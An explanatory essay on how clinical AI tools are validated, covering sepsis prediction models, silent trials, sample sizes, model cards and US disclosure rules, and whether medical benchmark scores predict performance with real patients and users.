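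Yang and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the stage of care at which the model is supposed to help. If a developer claims that a model warns of sepsis before anyone suspects it, the developer should count only predictions made before the first sign of suspicion in the record. That sign might be a doctor's note, an order for a test or a first dose of antibiotics. All are imperfect. Doctors often write notes late, and some hospitals order certain tests routinely, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis with different signs. Removing test orders from the model's inputs is not enough to hide the staff's suspicion from it, since worried staff also take vital signs more often.

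A claim that a model detects deterioration before clinicians do requires still more evidence. Reviewers must establish when the deterioration first became recognisable, using only what the record contained at the time. For a patient recovering from pancreatic surgery, they might see the results available by 6 a.m. on the third day and judge whether recovery was on course, without knowing what happened next. This would take a lot of expert time, and the paper presents no data from trying it.

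A model that works only after a patient's testing has begun may still help doctors decide which patients to see first, but a hospital should not rely on it to find patients whom everyone has overlooked. Testing the model locally does not automatically reveal this difference. All three AUROCs in the table come from the same model in the same hospital, and a team that counted every score would have reported 0.87.

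### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four had trained it locally.

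| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site, and most of its accuracy remained when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were also fairly accurate this time. But most alerts were still false, and the sites differed widely. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

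One weakness of the study is that the model was already live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. These orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert could help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

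### A silent trial, step by step

A silent trial is another name for shadow deployment, one of the FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, ran one for the revised Epic model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024.

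Testing begins with the data feed. The team matched each of the model's inputs to the equivalent entry in its own records, trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, and then left it unchanged while it produced a score every 15 minutes. A live feed is a better test than an old database, where staff may have filled in or corrected results afterwards. It can also reveal gaps that depend on local routines. For example, the revised model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason but only 10% of Emory's. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals also log delays and how often the system disagrees with clinicians.

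Next, before it sees the results, the hospital sets a cut-off, ideally using older records. If it chooses the cut-off that looks best on the trial's own patients, the trial will overstate performance, especially when there are few cases. Dutta and colleagues chose theirs this way, but with 5,832 sepsis cases the effect was probably tiny. A cut-off of 9 caught 82% of the cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

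The next step is to determine which patients had sepsis, independently of the model's scores. Human reviewers should not see the scores, and should also examine some unflagged patients to find cases the model missed. Mass General Brigham instead used computer queries based on three standard definitions and checked the queries against 35 patient records. Depending on the definition, the queries found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could make the model look considerably better or worse.

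Tests should separately check how well a model performs before clinicians recognise sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly when they counted only scores from before that point. But under the definition they had used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order. Excluding scores from after blood cultures or antibiotics caused no similar drop. Their conclusion is therefore too favourable, at least for patients whose doctors have not yet ordered a lactate test.

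The hospital also breaks the results down by subgroup. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. These results might justify turning on the model only in the emergency department. Results looked similar across racial groups, but one group had only 36 sepsis cases, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

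Finally, the hospital decides whether to go live. Xu, Bao and colleagues recommend setting the acceptance criteria in advance, naming the people responsible and preparing a way to switch the system off. At Mass General Brigham, the decision would depend largely on whether staff could assess nearly nine flagged patients for every case of sepsis, but also on whether the alerts came early enough to matter. The median alert came 3.4 hours before patients met the sepsis criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that point. They may have been quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy ward, but the result suggests that doctors would already suspect sepsis when many of the alerts arrived.

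A silent trial can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* treats such a trial as an intermediate step, followed where appropriate by a study of the effect on care.

### How many cases a local test needs

Suppose a silent trial finds 100 patients with sepsis and the model flagged 80 of them. The sensitivity is 80%, but a different 100 patients could easily have given 75% or 85%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

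(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of sick patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Patients with sepsis | Flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

With 100 sepsis cases, the hospital could not distinguish a model that catches 85% of cases from one that catches 72%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the smaller group, here the patients with sepsis, should include at least 100 to 200 cases. Adding thousands of patients without sepsis would make the estimate of specificity more precise, but not the estimate of sensitivity.

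Small hospitals can struggle to collect 100 cases. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a US category of small and mostly rural hospitals, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months under the broadest definition. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to reach 100. Under the narrowest definition, they had 19 cases, and each would need almost five years, by which time Epic might well have replaced the model.

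### Sharing the work

A small hospital may also have nobody who can match inputs, write queries and analyse the results, and it would have to repeat this work for each product and each major update. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends local checks of radiology AI but acknowledges that people often can't feasibly check every model at every site, because clinicians' time is limited and expensive.

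They would build the checks into a shared platform that runs many products. The platform could confirm that each scan shows the right body part, compare the model's output with local diagnoses and check for unusual inputs. Some of the paper's authors work for deepc, which sells such a platform, but the argument is reasonable. Most of the engineering is the same for every hospital, so the platform's owner has to do it only once.

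Hospitals can also pool their results. The four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the same analysis separately and combined the findings without sharing patient data. Pooling solves the problem of too few cases, but an average can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose five small hospitals have 20 sepsis cases each, and the model catches 18 at each of four hospitals but only 8 at the fifth. The pooled sensitivity of 80% looks fine, but the model misses most of the cases at the fifth hospital.

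The fifth hospital's own 20 cases would be enough to reveal this. Catching 8 of 20 gives an interval of 22% to 61%, well below 80%. So a small local test can detect a serious failure even though it can't confirm good performance precisely. A small hospital could reasonably rely on pooled results for the expected sensitivity and use its own first 20 or so cases to check for a serious failure.

Outside laboratories with specialist staff and no stake in the sale could test a model on records from many hospitals. They would be good at detecting shortcuts, since they could compare results across scanners and sites. But they could not test a hospital's own data feed. They would also have trouble with products like the revised Epic model, because the trained version does not exist until the hospital produces it. A laboratory could evaluate Epic's training method on several hospitals' records, but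 that would not show that the version running in a particular hospital works.

Researchers could find out whether pooled testing is enough by leaving out one hospital at a time. They would use the other hospitals' results to forecast sensitivity, predictive value and calibration at the omitted one, then compare the forecast with the results of its own silent trial. If the two nearly always led to the same decision about whether to use the model and at what cut-off, the local trial would add little. The COVID-19 model would clearly fail this test, because its calibration varied so widely. For the revised Epic model, results from three of the health systems would probably have given a fair idea of the AUROC at the fourth, but not of the right cut-off. Four large health systems are too few for a proper comparison, which would need dozens of hospitals, including the small ones that have the most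 to gain from pooling.

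## The case for disclosure by the maker

Before a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it has to know exactly what the maker claims. Epic's AUROC for its first sepsis model differed from Michigan's partly because the two teams defined sepsis differently. A hospital that did not know Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis could easily have blamed its own data feed for the difference.

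Advocates of disclosure argue that buyers, clinicians and courts can check a claim only if the maker publishes what it is based on. A claim of "90% sensitivity" with no further detail is almost impossible to refute, because the maker can blame any bad result on the wrong patients, cut-off or definition. Once the maker has stated all three, a bad result on matching patients counts against the claim. Publication also makes each check more useful, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a published study can warn every buyer, while a silent trial helps only one hospital.

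### What a model card contains

The usual format is a model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. The intended use and exclusions define which patients the claim covers. A buyer can use the descriptions of the training and test populations to work out whether the test was external and how closely the tested patients resemble its own. The reference standard is the method that determined who was really ill, such as a biopsy or a panel of radiologists. Sensitivity and specificity apply only to the threshold and software version the maker tested. Subgroup results and known failures help the buyer predict where the product will do badly.

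The card below, for a tool that looks for collapsed lungs, is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version on sale | 2.3 |
| Intended use | Moves emergency chest X-rays of adults with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18; patients who already have a chest drain |
| Training data | 210,000 X-rays from four university hospitals, 2016–2022 |
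| Test data | 4,000 X-rays from two other hospitals, 2024; 200 showed a collapsed lung |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the tool's output; a third settled disagreements |
| Threshold | Flags scores of 0.40 or more |
| Results | Sensitivity 90% (180 of 200); specificity 95% (3,610 of 3,800) |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity 94% for patients standing up (141 of 150) and 78% for patients lying down (39 of 50) |
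| Version tested | 2.1 |
| Known failures | Misses small collapses at the top of the lung; mistakes skin folds for a collapse |

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 emergency chest X-rays a year, 1% of which show a collapsed lung. If the card's figures hold there, the tool will catch 90 of the 100 cases and raise 495 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags will be correct. In the maker's test, where 5% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, 49% of the flags were correct. A hospital that saw only the 49% figure might tell its radiologists to expect far fewer false alarms than they would get.

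A trauma centre has a different problem, because badly injured patients often can't stand. If four in five of its patients with a collapsed lung have their X-ray lying down, the centre should expect a sensitivity of about 81%. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the figure for patients lying down comes from only 50 cases and has a 95% interval of 65% to 87%.

The buyer would also notice that the maker tested version 2.1 but sells 2.3, and could ask for a comparison of the two on the same X-rays. The buyer could not learn from the card whether radiologists reach urgent patients sooner with the tool, because the maker measured only accuracy.

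### Reporting guidelines

A card summarizes each study in a few lines, so a reader who doubts one of those lines needs the full study. Researchers have agreed on checklists of what such studies should report, and the table lists four that apply to clinical AI.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome, with or without machine learning | Source of the patients, missing data, calibration |
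| TRIPOD-LLM | Large language models in healthcare | Model version, prompts, how people graded the output |
| STARD-AI | How accurately an AI test diagnoses a condition | Reference standard, threshold, origin of the test data |
| DECIDE-AI | Small, early studies of AI advice in live patient care | Who used the system, how it fitted into their work, errors and harms |

The accuracy study behind the invented card would follow STARD-AI, and a first small study of radiologists using the tool on real patients would follow DECIDE-AI. A study of a sepsis risk score would follow TRIPOD+AI.

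These guidelines set no minimum standard for results or sample size, so a study can follow every item and still be tiny or report a bad result. They also apply only when somebody writes up a study, and a journal that requires them cannot make a company submit a paper.

### The US rule on source attributes

The United States went further for certified health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies it, issued a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* describes the rule's purpose as giving clinicians a consistent set of basic facts so that they could judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, so the rule had a wide reach.

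The duty to disclose began in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These covered the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, known risks and limits, training data, validation, performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

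The rule had a large gap. It applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that bought a separate X-ray product from another firm would generally have had to negotiate for the same information.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement, which ONC called the AI "model card" requirement. The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

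The argument about utility has some force, since a document that nobody uses costs money and protects no one. But the duty was less than a year old when ONC proposed to end it. Its main benefit might also be hard to see in patient care, because when a hospital reads a card and rejects the tool, there are no patients treated with it to study. There is some evidence that hospitals used the information, though it does not show that patients were safer. *ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide to running clinical AI, requires the 31 attributes in its checklist for accepting a new tool. According to the guide, the rule led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards as their standard format.

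ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it was much narrower than the proposal. ONC had planned to delete 34 of its 60 certification criteria but deleted 14. The final rule still dropped the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. That figure also covers the 14 deleted criteria, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the model cards.

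Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The old duty was therefore still formally in force in early December.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who can spot a missing item. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector had asked the government for help evaluating AI tools. Removing a standard set of facts about those tools seems likely to make evaluation harder.

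The FDA has a separate route to disclosure through the labelling of medical devices. Its draft guidance recommends fuller labels and clearer reporting of how a maker validated a device, but does not bind makers. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, urged the agency to finalise the guidance.

### Duties in the EU and the UK

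European Union device law requires makers to compile technical documentation, including their clinical evidence, and to supply instructions for use. An independent body reviews the documentation for most AI software, but buyers and the public have no general right to see it. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would add a duty to tell users a high-risk system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

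UK device law also relies on instructions for users and a technical file that the regulator can inspect. In England, the NHS clinical safety standards further require the maker to produce a hazard log and safety case.

Buyers can fill some of the gaps by asking developers for information. Jenko, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed EU and US rules and wrote separate lists of questions for developers and for the organisations that adopt their systems. They suggest using the lists in public procurement and accreditation. A public buyer that made the answers a condition of purchase could get much of the information a disclosure law would provide, at least for its own use.

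### What audits of public summaries can show

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears, and researchers can audit these summaries by checking each one for a fixed set of items. The audit of 691 devices described earlier, for example, found that only six had a reported randomised trial.

Such counts are hard to interpret because a study missing from a summary may never have been done, or the maker may have done it and left it out. Abulibdeh and colleagues apparently missed the Swedish MASAI trial because of such a gap. An audit of summaries therefore directly measures what makers disclose, but is only an indirect measure of the evidence that exists.

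Advocates can use this weakness to argue for disclosure. If makers had to list every study of a product, including the disappointing ones, a blank entry would mean that no study existed, and buyers could treat it as a warning. Currently, a firm that ran a good subgroup analysis and kept it private looks the same as a firm that never ran one.

### Master files for foundation models

A firm that builds a product on someone else's foundation model may lack the facts it needs to fill in a card, such as how the developer trained the model. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that this can make it hard for the firm to ensure quality and safety.

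The voluntary master file in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is meant to address this. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, explained the idea to MedTech Dive by comparing it with an arrangement for drugs. A firm that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or methods to the drug companies that buy the capsules, but the FDA needs that information to assess a drug in those capsules. The firm can therefore give it to the FDA alone.

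For a chatbot that advises people with chest pain, the foundation model's developer would send a confidential file to the FDA and authorise the chatbot's maker to refer to it in its own application. FDA reviewers would read the file and the application together, and the chatbot's maker would never have to see the file. According to Hall Render, the file could include the origin of the training data, known limitations and failure modes, results on healthcare benchmarks, subgroup performance, and commitments about updates. If ten firms built devices on the same model, the developer would have to supply this information only once.

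The weakness of this arrangement is that developers have little incentive to take part. A capsule maker sells to drug companies, so a file that helps them win approval also helps its own sales. A firm that sells a general model to every industry probably does only a small part of its business in medical devices. It would have to document how its model fails, keep the file current through frequent updates, and accept that a court might ask for it. Submitting the file would not get the model authorised for medical use, and the firm could still sell the model to device makers without submitting anything.

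The FDA could strengthen the incentive by expecting more testing from device makers whose underlying model has no file. Device makers would then prefer models with files, which would give developers who wanted their business a reason to write files. This would only work if device makers could realistically switch models and their business was large enough for developers to care about losing it.

Even a complete file would not satisfy most advocates of disclosure, because hospitals, clinicians and outside researchers would see none of it and would have to trust the FDA's judgement. As a compromise, makers could keep the architecture and training methods secret but publish the known limitations and subgroup results, which are more useful to a hospital and probably less useful to a competitor. In the meantime, Hall Render advises firms to secure audit rights and notice of updates by contract.

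### Who should answer for a generative device

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and one of the main disputes was over who should be accountable when a generative device goes wrong. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

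The case for disclosure by the maker is largely right about testing. A maker can run thousands of cases through a device before releasing it, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and often can't tell how the device produced it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors are accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Law360 reported in 2024 that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected to a federal anti-discrimination rule on these grounds. If an algorithm led to discrimination against a patient, Ehrenfeld said, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now".

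The case for holding clinicians accountable is that they decide what happens to the patient. Jenko and colleagues write that accountability for any AI tool "ultimately rests on the user of the tool", although they expect regulators, professional bodies and developers to support that user. The US health department used similar reasoning when it proposed the rule that Ehrenfeld later criticised. In a passage quoted by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), it wrote that providers remain responsible when they act on an algorithm they did not design. A doctor may also have information that the device lacks, such as that a patient never takes the pills on their medication list.

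Business groups want regulators to count a clinician's involvement in an AI tool's favor when assessing risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to consider whether a human reviews an output before anyone acts on it, and how well qualified that person is. It contrasts a patient tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, foundation model providers and health systems, is discussing risk here, not blame. But a maker that gets a lower risk rating because a doctor will check the output is relying on that doctor to catch the tool's errors. The maker should have to show that doctors do catch them, since the experiments described earlier found that people often follow bad AI advice.

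When the FDA's advisers discussed generative devices, they did not agree on whether responsibility lay with manufacturers or with health systems, according to RAPS's *Generative AI*. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance was probably more important than national governance, because values are often local. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted in MedTech Dive, takes a position between the two sides. She thinks vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", while hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

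Disclosure would settle some of these cases. Suppose a hospital used the invented X-ray tool on children and it missed a collapsed lung. The hospital should answer for that, because the card excludes children. If the tool caught only 60% of cases among standing adults, the maker should answer, because it had reported 94%. If the tool missed a collapsed lung in a patient who was lying down, the hospital had fair warning of roughly one miss in five such cases, and it should have had a radiologist look at those X-rays promptly anyway. Without the card, the hospital and the maker would probably argue in all three cases over what the maker had known and what the hospital should have guessed.

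A maker could abuse this arrangement to avoid blame by listing a hundred possible failures, most of them unlikely, and then pointing to the list whenever something went wrong. Requiring a measured rate for each important failure would help, because the maker would have to separate common problems from rare ones. This is harder for generative devices, because nobody can list every input in advance.

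### Weak studies and unread documents

A maker can complete every line of a model card and still report a poor study. Suppose the X-ray tool's maker tested it on 40 X-rays, ten of which showed a collapsed lung, and the tool caught nine of the ten. The maker could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 98%. A busy manager might notice only the 90%, though someone trained in statistics would immediately see that ten cases of collapsed lung are too few for a reliable estimate.

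Disclosure helps hospitals decide what to test and makes the results easier to interpret, but it doesn't replace the test. If Epic had published its full method for the first sepsis model, an expert would have noticed the billing codes and doubted the AUROC. But probably no one could have worked out from the document how poorly the model would do at Michigan. Researchers had to run it on Michigan's own patients to find that out.

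A card can also be wrong, through carelessness or dishonesty. Publication deters this only if someone checks the card and the maker is penalized if it is false. Regulators can impose penalties, and Pieces Technologies accepted disclosure terms in a settlement with Texas over its advertised error rates. Specific claims are easier to prove false, so makers who expect enforcement may prefer to write vaguely. A standard format with required numbers leaves less room for vagueness.

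The bigger doubt is whether people read the documents. A hospital with 40 predictive tools would have 1,240 source attributes to track. A doctor who has just received a sepsis alert will not look up the model's training data, and should not have to. The most likely readers are the few people who choose the hospital's software, and they may read a card once, before buying. The limits that matter during care would be more useful on the screen. For example, the X-ray tool could show a short warning on every scan of a patient lying down, so that the radiologist does not take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

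Researchers could measure how much model cards help by asking purchasing committees at many hospitals to assess the same set of products, some with a serious flaw such as a test on the wrong patients. Half the committees, chosen at random, would get full model cards and the other half the usual sales material. If the committees with cards rejected the flawed products no more often than the others, ONC's argument about utility would look much stronger. If they rejected far more of them, dropping the requirement would look like a mistake.

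## Do test scores predict results in use?

Developers usually report a system's good exam scores on its model card. People who want AI to be examined the way clinicians are treat these scores as real evidence of how the system will do with patients, while people who want outcome trials think they predict much less. A system can do worse with patients than its score suggests because it answered the exam questions without the ability being tested, because its users got less out of it than the examiners did, or because clinicians missed the errors they were supposed to catch. The evidence on each is quite different.

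### Whether the score reflects the ability

Many medical benchmarks ask questions about an image, and a correct answer seems to show that the model read the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested whether this holds for nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 219 images in which an expert had outlined a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel, and used software to fill in the lesion to match its surroundings. A model that relies on the lesion should then stop reporting it. In a second copy of each image, they kept the lesion and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere, to check whether a model was only reacting to signs of editing.

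The nine models were correct on 83–89% of the original images, but they still reported a finding on 41–62% of the images after the erasure. The ordinary score was a poor predictor of this, since models within 6 percentage points of each other on the original images were about 20 points apart on the erased ones. Gemini 4 Argon did best, answering "absent" or declining to answer on 59% of the erased images and on about 12% of the images with an edit elsewhere, a difference of 47 points. A model that ignored the image would have a difference of zero.

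Some of the lesions probably survived the editing. Two specialists, who did not know which images the researchers had edited, still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. On the 20 images they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time, with a 95% interval of 32% to 56%. So imperfect erasure explains part of the result but not most of it.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images like these. It reported only 10% of the erased lesions and was still correct on 85% of the originals. But it did no better than the model they started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing one patient with and without a polyp in view. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from another hospital. A test designed to catch shortcuts can therefore give a misleading score once developers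 train for it.

Removing the whole image is a cruder test, and current models seem to handle it better. When Gurram and colleagues showed nine models a plain grey picture, none reported a finding and all asked for a better image. Earlier models handled missing images badly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that their makers have since replaced, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models still kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average.

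The same researchers trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, leaving out the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer choices were written. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard would have ranked it first, even though it can't read an X-ray.

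Such results could arise because the written case gives away the answers to some questions, so the image isn't needed. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, therefore had clinicians pick out 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* set that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. Each had five choices, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them. When the researchers shuffled the choices, its score without images fell to 32%, and when they replaced all the wrong choices with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to 20%. Much of the 38% therefore came from the familiar wording and order of the choices.

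A rough correction for this is:

share of the other questions that the image helped answer = (score with image − score without) / (1 − score without)

For GPT-5, the corrected score is (0.66 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 46%. The correction assumes that the model would get the same questions right either way, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but 46% is probably a better guide than 66% to how well it reads images.

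### Taking away the right answer

On text-only exams, a model may also pick the right choice because it looks like the usual answer to that kind of question. To test for this, researchers replace the correct choice with "none of the other answers". A candidate who has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, did this on a large scale with 21 models. The score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77% to 47%. That drop combines the effects of the substitution and two other changes, both of which required the model to list every correct statement instead of picking one option. The study included no flagship commercial models, so it provides little evidence about the best systems on sale.

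*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, isolated the effect of the substitution. It altered 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
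|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two of the six models designed to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, so their scores may well fall less than those of the older models did.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions. That standard seems too strict. Candidates are meant to choose the best answer, and once it is removed, the second best may still be defensible. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study didn't test any. Models may also avoid the new option because it is rarely right. *None of the Others* (2025), which applied the same technique to general exams, suggested this as a reason why some models scored below random guessing.

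A model can also have the opposite bias. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model in the Polish study, scored higher on the altered exams because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct" regardless of the question. An examiner can catch both biases by mixing in questions where "none" is an option but is wrong.

A more natural test is to remove the answer choices altogether, since doctors don't get a list of possible answers with each patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models, most of them released within the past year or so, on 2,576 exam questions. The models averaged 82% with the choices and 51% without them, and scores fell most for the two models with specialist medical training.

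Part of that fall comes from the questions, because a question about the next step in treatment may have several reasonable answers, but only the one in the answer key counts. Lasik and colleagues used only questions that make sense without choices, and their best model still averaged 63%. Another language model graded the answers and was, if anything, too lenient. It accepted 270 of 743 sample answers, while medical experts accepted 220. So multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model can answer without choices, though probably by less than 31 points.

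### Questions the model has already seen

Because the standard exam questions are public, contamination could account for part of a high score.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that the models had trained on the test questions. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. Every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by an average of 7 points when it answered with the choices and 15 points when it answered without them.

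But most correct answers were to questions that the models could not reconstruct. Depending on the model, they answered 56–71% of all the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them, and both reconstructed and correctly answered 7–25%. This is decent evidence that memory does not account for most of the score, but it isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a question it could not write out. The link between reconstruction and accuracy is also ambiguous, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to guess from their answer choices.

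Keeping some questions secret gives a cleaner check. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) later published 30% of the cases in their benchmark and kept 70% private. To see how leaked answers would affect scores, they gave two models the public cases and answers. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the other models they tested showed this pattern, which is unsurprising because the cases had only just come out. The comparison will become more useful as the public cases spread. Another approach is to keep replacing the questions, as Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) do in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a benchmark that researchers can regenerate.

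Contamination seems to be a smaller problem than the answer choices, so an examiner who could make only one change to a multiple-choice benchmark should probably remove the choices.

### What users get out of the model

Even if a model has the ability being tested, its score may not predict results in use. In most benchmarks, the model receives a complete, well-written case and an examiner grades everything it writes, but a real user decides what to tell the model and which parts of its answer to act on.

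In a University of Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care, some with the help of an LLM. The models did far better when given the scenarios directly than people did when using them, and those people did no better than a control group. Information was lost when users left out details the model needed, and when they did not adopt a correct condition that the model mentioned. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites this study as one of several that found a large gap between evaluation and deployment.

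Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for two. Although doctors know which details matter, the plans they wrote with access to AI scored below those the leading models produced alone. They were still better than the plans written without AI.

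In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made an appropriate recommendation that the doctor then left out of the plan. If the doctors had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's suggestions alone. The doctors had useful ideas that the model lacked. In the cases where doctors used the chat, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages.

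Some of this loss may not matter to patients. Many of the items the grader counted as omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may do routinely without writing them down.

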